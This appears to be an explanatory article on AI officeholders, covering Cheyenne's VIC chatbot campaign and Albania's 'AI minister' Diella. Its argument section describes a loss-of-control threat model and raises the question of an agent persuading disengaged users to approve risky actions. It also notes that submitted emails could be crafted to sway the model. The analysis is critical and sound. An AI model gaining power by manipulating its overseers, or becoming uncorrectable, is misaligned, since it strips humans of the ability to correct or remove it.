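# AI mayors and AI heads of state: should a more capable AI hold public office?

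## What it means to give a public office to an AI

Giving a public office to an AI means letting it do some or all of the work that voters or governments now entrust to a mayor, minister or president. Supporters usually argue that a capable enough system would govern better than the humans available. Opponents reply that governing well is different from having the right to govern, or that humans who hand power to machines might never get it back. Others want AI in government only to assist human officeholders.

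People proposed giving public office to an AI before current systems made it look feasible. *Could a robot be president?* (Kirkpatrick, 2017) relayed a Politico article about a small group of scientists and thinkers who wanted a computer to run the United States as soon as the technology allowed. Nover's *Introducing VIC, your AI mayor* later reported that Victor Miller was running for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, on a pledge to leave executive decisions to VIC, a bot he had made with ChatGPT. Albania's government has given a ministerial post to a program called Diella, which a humorous column in The Daily Beast, *My Fellow Americans, It's Time to Elect an AI President*, described as an experiment under human monitoring.

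### What an officeholder does

An officeholder is whoever has the legal power to make an office's decisions and answers for them. The job has several parts, and an AI might do some of them well and others hardly at all. *Understanding City Government Structures in Texas*, a guide from the Immigrant Legal Resource Center, describes the powers of Houston's mayor. The mayor sets priorities through sole control of the agenda for council meetings. The mayor also makes decisions, above all in preparing the budget, and runs an administration, appointing department heads without the council's approval. As the city's official representative, the mayor speaks for its people, and answers for the results to voters, who can choose somebody else at the next election.

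Few mayors have that much power. The National League of Cities' *Cities 101 Mayoral Powers* describes a continuum in American cities from "strong" to "weak" mayors, and at the weak end the mayor may have no veto and little control over city departments. In Minnesota's statutory cities, a mayor has the same powers as any other council member, plus a few duties such as presiding at meetings and signing documents, according to the League of Minnesota Cities' *Mayor's Power*. An AI in that office would have one vote on the council. The term "AI mayor" can therefore mean anything from that role to control of a large city's staff and money.

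National office varies in a similar way. A head of state is a country's highest-ranking official, often a monarch or a president, while a head of government leads the ministers and runs the executive from day to day. In the United States one person holds both posts, but India and the United Kingdom separate them and give the head of state mostly ceremonial powers. Charles de Gaulle thought a head of state should embody the spirit of the nation. It would be strange to ask this of software, and skill at weighing evidence has little to do with it, so the case for an AI president is mostly about the head of government's work.

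### Language models and agents

The AI in current proposals is usually a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT. Developers train such a model on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. A language model by itself only produces text, but an AI agent can also act, for instance by searching the web, running code or submitting a form. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines agents as software systems that include one or more AI models and take actions within some environment. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that there is no agreed definition: OpenAI stresses that agents complete tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and choice of tools. The rough distinction is enough for a public office,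 because it separates a chatbot that can write the budget speech from an agent that, with the right access, can move the money.

AI agents have improved very fast at work relevant to AI research and development, according to a November 2026 update from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). METR rates models by how long the tasks they can finish would take a human. Faisal (2026), relaying a report by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, wrote that the best models can finish tasks that would take a human about a working week. Results from real work are more modest. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 35% of research tasks of four to eight hours on their own in October, up from 13% in March. Naam, in *The Most Important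 Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that company data of this sort prove the benchmark charts badly overstate what AI can do outside a test.

AI models' judgment is weaker than either figure suggests. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Much of a mayor's work is probably more like designing those evaluations than like writing code that either runs or fails.

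### From drafting to holding office

Delegation is giving another the power to decide, partly or fully, with or without a way to take it back. Suppose a city must close a $10 million gap in next year's budget, and the choice has come down to shutting two library branches or putting off road repairs. An AI system could have more or less of that choice:

1. The AI drafts. The mayor has already decided to keep the libraries open. The system writes up the budget and checks the sums, and the mayor edits the result.
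2. The AI recommends. The system goes through the city's accounts and proposes closing the branches, with reasons. The mayor reads the reasons and then chooses, perhaps against the advice.
3. The AI decides unless a human objects. The system's budget, library closures included, goes to the council on Friday. The mayor can stop it before then, but a mayor who is busy that week has in effect agreed.
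4. A human signs whatever the AI decides. The mayor promised voters to follow the system, and signs the closures while privately thinking them a mistake.
5. The AI holds the office in law. The city charter names the system as mayor, and the budget goes to the council without any human signature.

Even an AI that held the office outright would have only the powers of that office. Strong mayors draft and propose a budget and can veto, as Ballotpedia's *Mayor-council government* describes, but the council remains the city's main legislature.

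In practice, a mayor who has promised to sign everything an AI decides has less say than one who can object each week, because the promise gives up that choice before the mayor takes office. Signing can look safer only because nothing happens without a human's signature. Miller was a proxy candidate, a human who stands for office promising to carry out an AI's decisions. This arrangement can still be reversed, since the mayor keeps the legal power and could break the promise, and voters who want their libraries open know whom to vote out. Once the charter names the AI, reversing the arrangement requires a change in the law.

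Engineers have used scales like this for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for the remote control of underwater machines. Feng and colleagues define five levels for AI agents, named after the user's role as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator runs the whole job and calls on the agent for help. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, borrows a coarser division from the debate over military drones. With a human "in the loop", the machine acts only on a human command. With a human "on the loop", it acts by itself but a human can override it. With the human "out of the loop", it acts by itself and no human can override it.

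All of these measure how involved a human is but leave out who has the legal power. That makes it hard to classify the mayor who signs everything, and so is in the loop on paper but not in practice.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, so developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action. If they are right, an AI that gets better at budgets does not gain more power over them unless a human grants it. But Danaher observes that some systems rely on factors too complex for people to understand, so a human who supervises one may be unable to second-guess it. If nobody at city hall can follow the grounds for closing the libraries, the mayor's freedom to refuse is worth little.

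### The performance argument

The performance argument is that if an AI would do a public job better than any available human, it should have the job. Eagleman (2026), in the podcast episode *Will It Someday Make Sense to Elect an AI President?*, gives the popular version by asking whether people's grandchildren will vote for a human or for a system that can find patterns in vast amounts of data, simulate millions of futures and govern more wisely than a person could.

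Philosophers have a stricter version of this argument, which Danaher adapts from David Estlund's work on "epistocracy", or rule by those who know more. Estlund warned people who judge governments purely by outcomes that if outcomes confer the right to rule, and some group is better at achieving them, then that group should apparently be in charge. If we replace the group with an AI and the state with a public office, the argument runs roughly as follows.

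1. Some results of government are better than others, however they come about, and people should judge an office by its results. (Moral)
2. An AI would make this office's decisions better, by that standard, than any human available. (Empirical)
3. Once in office, the AI would go on making those better decisions, and the administration would carry them out. (Empirical)
4. Whoever would do a public job best should have it. (Moral)
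5. Therefore the AI should have the office.

Most of the public excitement is about whether AI makes better decisions, which researchers can test. How it would behave once in office is harder to establish. That depends on alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues the aims people intend it to pursue. A system could be very good at balancing budgets and still pursue the wrong aim, such as the smallest deficit this year even if that means neglecting the water pipes.

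A mayor's job includes representing people and answering to them, as well as making good decisions. Someone could therefore accept that the best candidate should get the post and that the AI makes better decisions, and still deny that the AI is the best candidate.

### Two objections and an alternative

Legitimacy is the right to rule, as distinct from skill at ruling. Whether enough skill can create the right is an old dispute in political philosophy, and one objection to AI officeholders starts from the answer no:

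1. Power over people needs more than good results. The right people must hold it, and they must use it by proper procedures. (Moral)
2. Making better decisions shows only that the results would be good. (True by definition, if "better" refers to results)
3. An AI in office would lack the authority, or could not meet the procedures. (Part moral, part empirical)
4. Therefore an AI could decide better than every human and still have no right to rule.

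Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, calls these the "what", "how" and "who" standards. His "how" standard includes people's ability to understand and contest decisions about them, and the review and possible dismissal of those in power. This is close to accountability, the obligation to explain decisions to others who can impose consequences, including removal. The mayor who closes the libraries has to face a public meeting and then an election. Humans might be able to switch an AI off, but it is unclear whether this would be a consequence for the AI in the way that losing an election is for a mayor.

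It is also unclear who would rule. Lazar argues that if the people who design or deploy a system keep effective control of it, they hold the power. If the company that built a city's AI mayor directs its decisions through retraining, the company in effect holds the office.

The claim that an AI would lack authority is the most open to challenge. If voters elected one under a law that allowed it, its defenders could say that its power came from the right people. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a reply to Danaher, addresses procedures instead. It argues that opaque government is illegitimate because it violates duties to the public, and that algorithms do not seem to be bound by such duties in the relevant sense, so standards made for human rulers may not apply to them. This gives an AI candidate limited help, because it could hardly claim to have met standards that do not apply to it.

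Loss of control is a separate worry. It means a state in which humans can no longer correct, overrule or remove the AI systems that decide for them, and it would be a disaster even on the view that only results matter:

1. Nobody can yet be confident that a capable AI will pursue the intended aims once it has power. (Empirical)
2. AI systems with enough power could become impossible for humans to correct or remove. (Empirical)
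3. Even a small chance of a mistake that nobody can undo outweighs a moderate improvement in government. (Moral)
4. Therefore humans should not give AI systems power that they might be unable to take back.

This is a strong objection to making an AI the head of a government with an army, but hardly an objection to giving an AI one vote on a small council, unless thousands of councils do the same. A defender of AI officeholders can reply that the delegation should be revocable, but a right to revoke is only useful to people who are paying attention. Feng and colleagues raise as an open question whether a misaligned agent could gradually persuade a disengaged user to approve risky actions and so gain autonomy.

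The alternative is a human-led office, whose decisions a human makes and answers for, with AI supplying analysis, drafts or advice. In the budget example this means stopping at drafts and recommendations. The argument for it is:

1. An AI that only analyses, drafts and advises can still bring most of its skill to an office. (Empirical)
2. A human officeholder can refuse the AI's advice, and voters or a legislature can remove the human. (Empirical)
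3. Keeping those powers of refusal and removal is worth more than the extra performance of an AI that decides alone. (Moral)
4. Therefore humans should hold the office and use AI as support.

Someone who argues this way can grant that the AI makes better decisions and still deny that a city has to give up the office to benefit from them. But it is doubtful whether the human would really refuse a recommendation. A mayor who accepts every one is signing whatever the AI decides, without having promised voters to do so. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of agents that need human approval. They also allow that when the material is complex enough, a human who steps in may make the result worse. So if the AI really is the better judge of budgets, overruling it will sometimes mean picking a worse budget, but a mayor who never does so contributes little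 beyond a signature and someone to vote out.

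## The chatbot that ran for mayor of Cheyenne, and other AI candidates

Victor Miller's 2024 campaign for mayor of Cheyenne, the capital of Wyoming, is probably the best-documented attempt to put an AI in elected office. Miller worked for the local library, both on the grounds crew and helping patrons with their computers. He didn't expect to win and didn't come close. But officials had to decide who the candidate was, and their answer would let almost anyone run a similar campaign.

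### A records request and a custom chatbot

The idea came from a dispute over public records. Wolfson (2024), in *Meet VIC, Wyoming's First AI Candidate Running For Cheyenne Mayor*, reported that the city attorney told Miller he could not file a request anonymously. The state ombudsman agreed with Miller that no Wyoming law forbade anonymous requests. The city then gave him the records as an exception but would not commit to changing its rule. Miller began to wonder whether an AI would handle such requests without errors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Wyoming mayoral candidate campaigns on having AI run the city* (2024), which drew on reporting by the Washington Post.

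Someone at city hall had apparently misread the law, and a language model given the statute might have read it correctly. Miller drew a much broader conclusion, that the model should run the city.

Miller built VIC (Virtual Integrated Citizen) as a custom version of ChatGPT by uploading city ordinances and other documents and writing instructions, which seem to have been brief. According to Wyoming Public Media's *Wyoming man seeks to make artificial intelligence the mayor of Cheyenne*, he told the model that it was running for mayor, and that it should try to be funny, look at things with a critical eye, and not be "wishy-washy" once it had voted. Wolfson adds that Miller told it to be sceptical of lofty proposals and never to change its votes.

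Miller would be what he called VIC's "meat avatar". He would give the bot the documents on each issue and do whatever it decided. He already answered reporters this way during the campaign, pasting their questions into the chatbot and sending back its answers. Emails from residents would go into VIC's stored material to inform later decisions. Miller would cut the ribbons and sign the papers. The arrangement would give VIC real power, because a mayor in Wyoming can appoint the heads of city departments, vote in the council and veto local legislation.

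VIC's output described the plan differently. When Wolfson asked about the lack of a human touch, the chatbot answered that Miller and a team of human collaborators would supply it, in "a partnership". Miller rejected this answer less than two weeks into the campaign. He said VIC was "humble bragging" and would make all the decisions.

### What Miller claimed for VIC

Miller's main claim was that VIC could read long documents in full and reach a conclusion in moments. He had sat in on a council meeting where officials referred to documents of more than 400 pages, and he thought elected officials only got the gist of such papers before they voted. He also said the city's ordinances were VIC's "bread and butter", and told Wolfson that it knew "all the laws".

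The claim about speed is plausible, and speed is an advantage if council members don't read their papers. The claim about knowing all the laws is less plausible. Fox Business' *Wyoming mayoral candidate promises to let OpenAI bot govern capital city* reports that AI experts warned the Washington Post that chatbots could give constituents incorrect information and would struggle with subjective choices. Miller's evidence was mostly demonstration. He took VIC to a meet-and-greet at the library, where its answers reportedly impressed many residents, but this tests fluency more than judgment. A more informative test would have been to run VIC on a year of old council business and compare its votes with what the council did and how things turned out.

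Miller also claimed that VIC would be free of corruption and personal agendas. This is partly plausible, since a chatbot has no relatives whose businesses it could favor. But he suggested that VIC could write an ordinance allocating some of the city's funds to improving VIC, perhaps by giving it a better memory and making it easier for citizens to access. He also pledged half of the mayor's salary to the same purpose and the other half to a nonprofit. These plans seem to conflict with his claim, because a human mayor who proposed spending city money on their own enhancement would probably be accused of having a personal agenda.

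Miller gave two answers about political bias. He told Wyoming Public Media that he had tried to plant biases in the model and that it had resisted them. But he told Thier (2024), in *The rise and fall of America's AI mayoral candidate*, that VIC was a mainstream OpenAI model and that research had found that those models leaned slightly left. Wyoming Public Media's reporter also asked him whether the city should take federal funds for a passenger train to Fort Collins, as a Democrat might want, or refuse them, as a Republican might. Miller suggested that an AI in office might seek "human input" on that question, to reflect the town's politics. This concedes a lot, because disputes like this are much of the reason cities elect a mayor, and Miller would apparently leave them to humans.

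Patrick Collins, the sitting mayor, gave his own example of a decision that he said the city would get wrong if it relied on data alone. People in Cheyenne felt unsafe at night in a downtown parking garage. The data didn't support their fear, but the city was installing emergency call boxes anyway because Collins wanted people to feel safe. The example is weaker than he thought, since residents' fear is also a fact that somebody could type into a chatbot, and VIC might well have recommended the call boxes. But data can't settle how much the city should spend on reassurance, and Miller never explained how VIC would decide that.

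### Why VIC could not stand and Miller could

Miller filed his papers on May 31, 2024, and wrote "Vic" where the form asked for his name. The city clerk, Kristina Jones, certified the application the same day.

Ten days later Chuck Gray, Wyoming's secretary of state and its top election official, wrote to Jones to object. Gray argued that only a "qualified elector" may run for office in Wyoming, according to Wolfson (2024) in *Chuck Gray Wants To Shut Down Wyoming's First AI Candidate*. That means a real person who is at least 18 and a US citizen, and VIC is none of these things. Gray accepted that Miller himself qualified, but thought the name on the form might also break the law, because candidates have to use the name they generally go by.

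Jones disagreed, but she never disputed that an AI is ineligible to run, as Lange (2024), a critic of the campaign, pointed out in *Wyoming Voters Deserve Better Than The Circus In Cheyenne*. Her position was that Miller was the candidate. Wolfson (2024), in *Cheyenne City Clerk Says Artificial Intelligence Candidate For Mayor Is OK*, reported her reasoning that Miller had filled out the paperwork in person, given his own contact details and met the statutory definition of a candidate. Whether he took direction from a chatbot made no difference. The city's form told applicants to write their name exactly as they wished it to appear, and Jones thought that only county or state officials had the authority to interfere.

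Laramie County announced in its July 5 statement, *Cheyenne mayoral candidate Victor Miller* (2024), that Miller's name would be on the ballot and that no AI was running. Miller might have had a case for using the name VIC, since Vic is a common short form of Victor. But he had spent weeks telling reporters that VIC was separate from him and that he was only its avatar. The county clerk, Debra Lee, took him at his word and concluded that he was not "generally known" as VIC. Miller told Cowboy State Daily, in *AI Candidate Can Run For Cheyenne Mayor, But Won't Be On Ballot* (2024), that he would add letters to the acronym until it spelled VICTOR MILLER.

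Eligibility in Wyoming therefore depends on who the candidate is, not on how the candidate plans to make decisions. It would be hard to write a rule that covered both. Wolfson observed that nearly all lawmakers rely on outside input. A candidate might promise to vote as the party leadership directs, or to follow a monthly poll of residents, and nobody would strike that candidate from the ballot. A law against taking direction from an AI would have to define how much reliance is too much, and someone would have to check whether officeholders stayed within that limit.

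Because Miller lost, nobody had to settle whether a mayor may legally hand the office's decisions to somebody else, which is a separate question from whether a candidate may run. A court might treat every veto Miller signed as Miller's own, whoever wrote it. Or it might hold that a mayor has a duty to exercise judgment, and that signing whatever the chatbot produces breaches that duty.

### What OpenAI did

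OpenAI acted before the county did. Its rules at the time barred people from building "applications for political campaigning and lobbying", according to Quartz's *Vote for me and I'll let AI call the shots*, and Miller hadn't asked for permission. The company first restricted VIC to Miller alone, then ended his access too later in June. A day before he was due to demonstrate VIC at the library, Miller opened a new account under a different email address and built a second version. Thier reported that this VIC 2.0, which used the same OpenAI service, worked identically, and it was still running in August.

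As enforcement this was feeble. The episode is more instructive about who would control an AI mayor. Had Miller won, OpenAI could have cut off the city's decision-maker in the middle of a budget for a breach of its terms of service, and neither the council nor the voters would have had any say. (The rule was about campaigning, so it's not clear that OpenAI would have minded VIC once the election was over.)

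Miller's fallback was to move VIC to Llama 3, a model that Meta lets people download and run themselves. That would have made VIC much harder to switch off, but a different model would have been making the decisions. Even if the name and instructions stayed the same, nobody could have promised voters that the new VIC would take the old one's position on the passenger train.

### The result, and the second attempt

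In the primary on August 20, 2024, Miller received 327 of 11,036 votes, just under 3%. Laramie County's *Election Summary Results Report* (2024), which is marked unofficial, lists him fourth of six candidates, 35 votes ahead of the fifth. Collins received 6,286. The top two candidates went on to the November election, as GZERO Media's *The AI who lost an election* correctly reported, but some outlets wrote as though Collins had already won another term.

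Miller was heartened, because he has few friends and relatives and most of those votes must have come from strangers. Gray thought that the message "did not resonate with voters". Neither reading can get much out of 327 votes. The ballot said only "Victor Miller", so some people may have picked him without having heard of VIC, and others may have meant it as a joke or a protest. (Surveys are a better guide to what the public thinks of government by AI.)

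In his concession letter, most of which he credited to VIC, Miller announced a new organisation, the Rational Governance Alliance. StateScoop's *Cheyenne, Wyoming, elects human mayor* gives its mission as a framework in which AI takes full responsibility for decisions in public office, with humans as "legal and physical intermediaries". Miller called himself the first "rationally bound delegate". He then stepped back from elections to work on the alliance and on a custom AI for governing, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Secretary of state rejects AI from registering for U.S. Senate* (2026). The alliance's work doesn't seem to have replaced the original arrangement, since in May 2026 Miller again offered himself as a meat avatar, this time for the United States Senate.

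Miller applied to be on the Republican primary ballot as just "Victor". Gray's office rejected the application over the name and asked him to resubmit it and clarify that he was a qualified elector "rather than an AI bot", according to the Wyoming Secretary of State's *Secretary Gray Denies AI on the Ballot* (2026). Miller did neither and sued in federal court. According to McFarland's *Cheyenne Artificial Intelligence Candidate Sues For Spot On The Ballot* (2026), the complaint made eleven claims, including that Gray was compelling Miller's speech by insisting on a surname and that no other candidate had been told to confirm being a person.

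The court denied Miller a temporary restraining order on May 29, finding that he was unlikely to succeed and had suffered no irreparable harm. On September 22, Judge Alan Johnson dismissed the case without prejudice, so Miller can file it again (Wyoming Public Media, *Judge denies Wyoming AI candidate*, 2026).

Gray presented the affair as a stand against AI on the ballot, but the law he applied was narrower. His office had invited Miller to reapply as a human being under his full name, and nothing in its account suggests that Miller would also have had to drop his pledge to obey VIC. Miller's 19-year-old nephew Landon, who made the same pledge, had meanwhile registered to run for a seat on Cheyenne's city council.

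### Tama, Russia, New Zealand and Brighton

Miller described himself as the first person to put AI directly on the ballot. Others had made similar claims before him, and press accounts of them are often imprecise about who was running. For instance, an opinion piece from the Turkish broadcaster TRT World says that "a machine named 'Michihito Matsuda'" came third in the 2018 race for mayor of Tama, in Tokyo. Matsuda is a man, and he was the legal candidate. He campaigned using the image of a robot and promised that AI would make the city's policies fairer. The piece also reports that he won a couple of thousand votes, but he received 4,013 and finished last of three candidates.

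The same piece also credits "Alice" with a couple of thousand votes. Alice, an AI voice assistant made by the technology company Yandex, ran for president of Russia in 2018 as "the president who knows you best". Its "votes" were most likely clicks of support on the campaign's website. They can't have been cast in the election, because all eight candidates on the ballot were human.

The entrepreneur Nick Gerritsen launched SAM in New Zealand in 2017 as a virtual politician that would chat with people online and learn what they cared about. TRT World expected SAM to run in the 2020 general election, but it never did.

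AI Steve did reach a ballot, in the British general election of July 2024, but only as the campaign persona of Steve Endacott, a businessman who stood as an independent in Brighton Pavilion. Voters could talk to an AI version of him at any hour. The campaign planned to turn those conversations into policies, which local people would vet and Endacott would follow when voting in Parliament. He received 179 votes.

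The performance argument applies differently to VIC than to AI Steve and SAM. Miller wanted VIC in office because he thought it would make better decisions than a human. Endacott's AI Steve was meant to find out what constituents wanted so that a human could act on it. Someone who thinks AI has terrible judgment could still support AI Steve, as long as it collects and reports their views accurately. But if 200 enthusiasts do most of the talking, the member of parliament will mostly represent them rather than the whole constituency.

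### What a proxy candidate's promise is worth

The candidates who reached a ballot were all human, so any power for the AI depended on what the human had promised. Suppose Miller had won and VIC had recommended closing two library branches where Miller's colleagues worked. As mayor, Miller could have openly broken his promise and refused to sign.

He could also have cheated in ways that are harder to spot. He might have left out a report on how many children use the branches, or worded the question differently. He might also have kept asking until he liked the result, since a language model often gives different answers to the same question. Miller offered to keep a camera on his laptop, which would catch the crudest cheating but wouldn't show documents he had never uploaded. He told Wolfson, "You need to trust me," although his campaign was founded on the idea that politicians can't be trusted.

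Miller was not the only person who could have shaped VIC's decisions. OpenAI could have changed the underlying model at any time. Residents' emails were to be added to VIC's stored material, so a developer seeking a permit could have tried to write one that would sway a language model. VIC's instructions also contained policy. "Never change your votes" was a policy, even if it sounds like a personality trait, and a bad one for a mayor who learns that a cost estimate was wrong by half and ought to reconsider. Miller typed in that rule by himself and could have deleted it just as easily.

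A more careful proxy could fix some of this by publishing the instructions and every exchange, committing to one version of the model, and letting somebody independent choose the documents and rerun the questions. Voters could then check whether the mayor was keeping the promise. But the arrangement is reasonably safe because the mayor can break the promise when the AI gets something badly wrong, and it delivers government by AI only if the mayor keeps it. Better procedures don't remove this conflict, since binding the mayor more firmly to the promise makes the mayor less useful as a safeguard.

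Miller's answer on accountability was, "Obviously, if you're voting for VIC, you're voting for Victor Miller," so voters would at least have known whom to remove. But it's hard to see what they could have blamed him for. He had told them he would have no more influence over VIC than any other resident, so if the libraries closed, he could truthfully say he had done what he promised.

Removing the human also doesn't remove the AI. Two years after Miller lost, VIC returned on different software, with his nephew Landon Miller as its human proxy. Landon "doesn't care about politics", according to the news release quoted in KGAB's *Campaign for Artificial Intelligence Cheyenne City Councilman Launched*. That may make him a more obedient proxy than a politician would be, but the threat of losing the next election has less effect on people who don't care about winning it.

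## Albania's AI minister

On September 11, 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a chatbot named Diella ("sun" in Albanian) as a member of his new cabinet. Unlike Victor Miller, who needed to win an election before he could hand an office to a chatbot, Rama had already won one. Diella was supposed to take corruption out of public procurement, and Albania made headlines as the first country with an AI minister. More than a year later, there was no public evidence that Diella had decided any tenders, and the country's Constitutional Court had found that it was not a minister.

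### From service portal to cabinet

Diella began as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal, where it helped people obtain official documents. It launched on January 12, 2025, according to a script that the government later gave the avatar, quoted in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. A commentary by EUISS (2025), the European Union's institute for security studies, puts the launch a year earlier, but the actor who played Diella signed her contract only in December 2024. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) runs the portal and the state's databases and IT systems. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta* (Pérez, 2026) reports that AKSHI built the chatbot with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, although EUISS had found no official document confirming this.

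Rama promised that Diella would manage and award all public tenders, and that Albania's tenders would become "100% free of corruption", as Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* relayed. He said ministries would give up their procurement decisions step by step. He later announced 83 more AI assistants, for members of parliament.

One in four users of Albanian public services admitted to having paid a bribe in the previous 12 months, according to EUISS, and corruption is a key obstacle to Albania's plan to join the European Union. Rama made a version of the performance argument in which the AI's advantage is that nobody can tempt or frighten it. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) quotes his interview with the New York Times, in which he said that technology has no friends, doesn't accept coffee and doesn't fear reprisals. He called Albania "a country of cousins", where it is hard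 to keep dealings fair.

The people who choose the software's data, write its instructions and read its output still have relatives they could favor, even though the software does not. Rama's argument works only if those people have less opportunity to cheat than the officials they replace.

On September 18, 2025, the avatar, in traditional Albanian dress, delivered a speech as minister on a large screen in parliament. The speech was a video made by AKSHI, so it was not evidence that Diella could do a minister's job. Five months later, Shehu (2026) reported in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that Diella was technically still a chatbot working within set limits. She quoted an IT expert, Besmir Semanaj, who saw no public evidence that it had begun to make decisions autonomously.

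Diella and the procurement software may be different systems. In *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, a policy paper for the civil society group European Movement Albania, Brojka (2026) concluded from public information and enquiries that AKSHI would buy a different AI system to work on tenders. If so, Diella would be the public face of software that didn't yet exist when Rama introduced the minister.

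The assistant has improved. By mid-November 2026 the government had released version 4.0, which lets people say what they need in ordinary language, then opens the right service and helps prepare the document. Through the avatar's script, the government claimed that the assistant had handled more than 3 million interactions since the launch, had helped with over 160,000 electronically sealed documents, and was handling about 20,000 interactions a day. These figures suggest that many Albanians use the portal's assistant, which is a decent achievement, but they cover requests for documents, not tenders.

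The same video presented a reform that would centralise procurement. According to the script, Diella would "contribute" to transforming procurement. Rama had originally said that Diella would award every contract.

### Who holds the minister's powers

The Bulgarian report *В Албания заведоха дело срещу виртуалния министър* pointed out that President Bajram Begaj signed individual decrees for 16 human ministers but none for Diella. The second article of his decree no. 331 of September 12, 2025, which appointed Rama as prime minister, also made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Decree no. 333, which appointed the rest of the cabinet three days later, contained a similar provision. So the officeholder from the start was a human, Rama, who had also announced the AI.

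Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down both provisions. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure without any basis in the constitution or the law. Ministers in Albania must be mentally competent adult citizens, and the members also argued that Diella, a program, did not qualify.

The court rejected the request on October 8, 2026, and published its reasons on November 9. According to *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), an Albanian news report on the judgment, the court found that it could not review the provisions as it would a law, because they were addressed to one person, Rama, and laid down no general rule. It also found that the members of parliament could not bring a dispute about the division of powers, because they had not identified any power of their own that the decrees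 infringed.

The judges found that nobody had appointed Diella to the Council of Ministers. They described it as an AI platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. The rules on who may become a minister therefore didn't apply to it, according to the passages quoted in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

The opposition had said that Diella could not be a minister. The court more or less agreed, and Rama's government won the case only because Diella was not a minister, which left nothing to annul. ATV stressed in *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* that the court had not confirmed that the appointment was constitutional. County officials in Wyoming had reasoned similarly when they put Miller on the ballot and left VIC off.

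Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They thought the court should have ruled on the substance of the case, because a minister must be a physical person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. They also thought that presenting Diella as a minister conflicted with the law on how the state is organised, so the government could not dismiss the title as a matter of image.

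The dissenters seem right that the title matters. A company that loses a contract and believes an impartial machine turned it down may not think to ask which official chose the criteria. Rama can also take credit for the machine's honesty and blame the machine when something goes wrong. A legal finding that Rama is responsible helps only if people know about it.

The majority did set limits on what a government may do with AI. A technological tool cannot "create, expand, transfer or replace" a public power, and responsibility stays with the official or body that holds that power by law. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) adds that the court required a clear legal basis, human oversight and a way to suspend a system if someone might have tampered with its data. One judge agreed with the result but objected that the court had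 gone beyond what the members of parliament had asked. The court probably did not need these limits to reject the request, so a later government might dispute how strictly they bind it.

Taken at face value, they would stop Albania from making an AI the legal holder of an office, and stop a ministry from formally transferring its contract awards to software. But an official who signs whatever the software recommends would still formally hold the power, and the judgment doesn't specify how much thought the official must give a decision before signing.

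Rama had by then moved a long way from his first announcement. He told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that "no machine carries democratic legitimacy", according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). He said every decision with public impact must be backed by a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person who can be held accountable. He now describes an office led by humans, with the AI as its symbol, and his position is close to that of people who oppose AI officeholders.

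### Anila Bisha's face and voice

Diella has the face and voice of Anila Bisha, an Albanian actor with a career of almost 40 years. Bisha says she was at home with her family, watching Rama present the cabinet on television, when she learned of Diella's promotion.

Her contract let the government use her image and voice for the assistant on e-Albania for one year, according to her court filing. Newsit.gr's *Αγωγή στον Ράμα κάνει η ηθοποιός πίσω από την ψηφιακή «υπουργό»* (2026) reported that the contract expired on December 31, 2025. She sued the Council of Ministers, Rama, AKSHI and a private company that helped make the avatar for €1 million in damages. Elton Peppo, a law professor in Tirana, told Shehu that the case was mainly about personal data. Under Albanian law, a person's face and voice are personal data, and any use beyond the agreed purpose or period is a breach.

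A government spokeswoman called the lawsuit absurd but welcomed the chance to settle the matter in court. Ta Nea reported in March 2026 that the Administrative Court in Tirana had refused to suspend Diella immediately but had allowed the main case to go ahead.

Bisha's complaint is about accountability as well as privacy. When a human minister makes an unpopular decision, people recognise the face and know whom to be angry with. Strangers now call Bisha "Minister Diella" in the street, and she says people harass her online. She worried about what the avatar would say in parliament, because she had no control over the script. The system's human face has directed public anger at someone who couldn't have changed anything it did.

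### Where corruption enters a tender

Whether software could prevent corruption in tenders depends on where the corruption happens. If the health ministry wants to buy 40 ambulances, for example, the purchase goes through roughly five stages, and people can corrupt each of them.

1. Officials write the specification, which sets out what the ministry wants and who may bid. An official who favours one dealer can copy the measurements of that dealer's van into the requirements, or demand a certificate that no other firm holds.
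2. The ministry invites bids. An official can set a deadline that only a firm with advance warning could meet, or leak the ministry's budget to a friend. The firms can also agree among themselves who will win, and the others then bid too high on purpose.
3. Evaluators score the bids on price and quality. A bribed evaluator can rate the favoured dealer's maintenance plan "sufficient" and a rival's nearly identical plan "not sufficient".
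4. The ministry awards the contract, and the losers may complain. An official can disqualify the best bidder over a missing stamp or cancel the tender and start again. Somebody can also threaten the firms that complain.
5. The ministry monitors delivery. Twenty ambulances might arrive without defibrillators and an inspector might sign for them anyway. Or the dealer wins with a very low price and then negotiates a higher one once the competition has gone.

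Software that scores bids could help when evaluators would otherwise use vague words to favor their friends. A procurement expert whom Brojka interviewed suggested that AI could give evaluators guiding questions and replace terms like "sufficient" with numbers. A system that applied the same criteria to both maintenance plans would make it harder for the bribed evaluator to cheat, and a record of each score would make cheating easier to find later.

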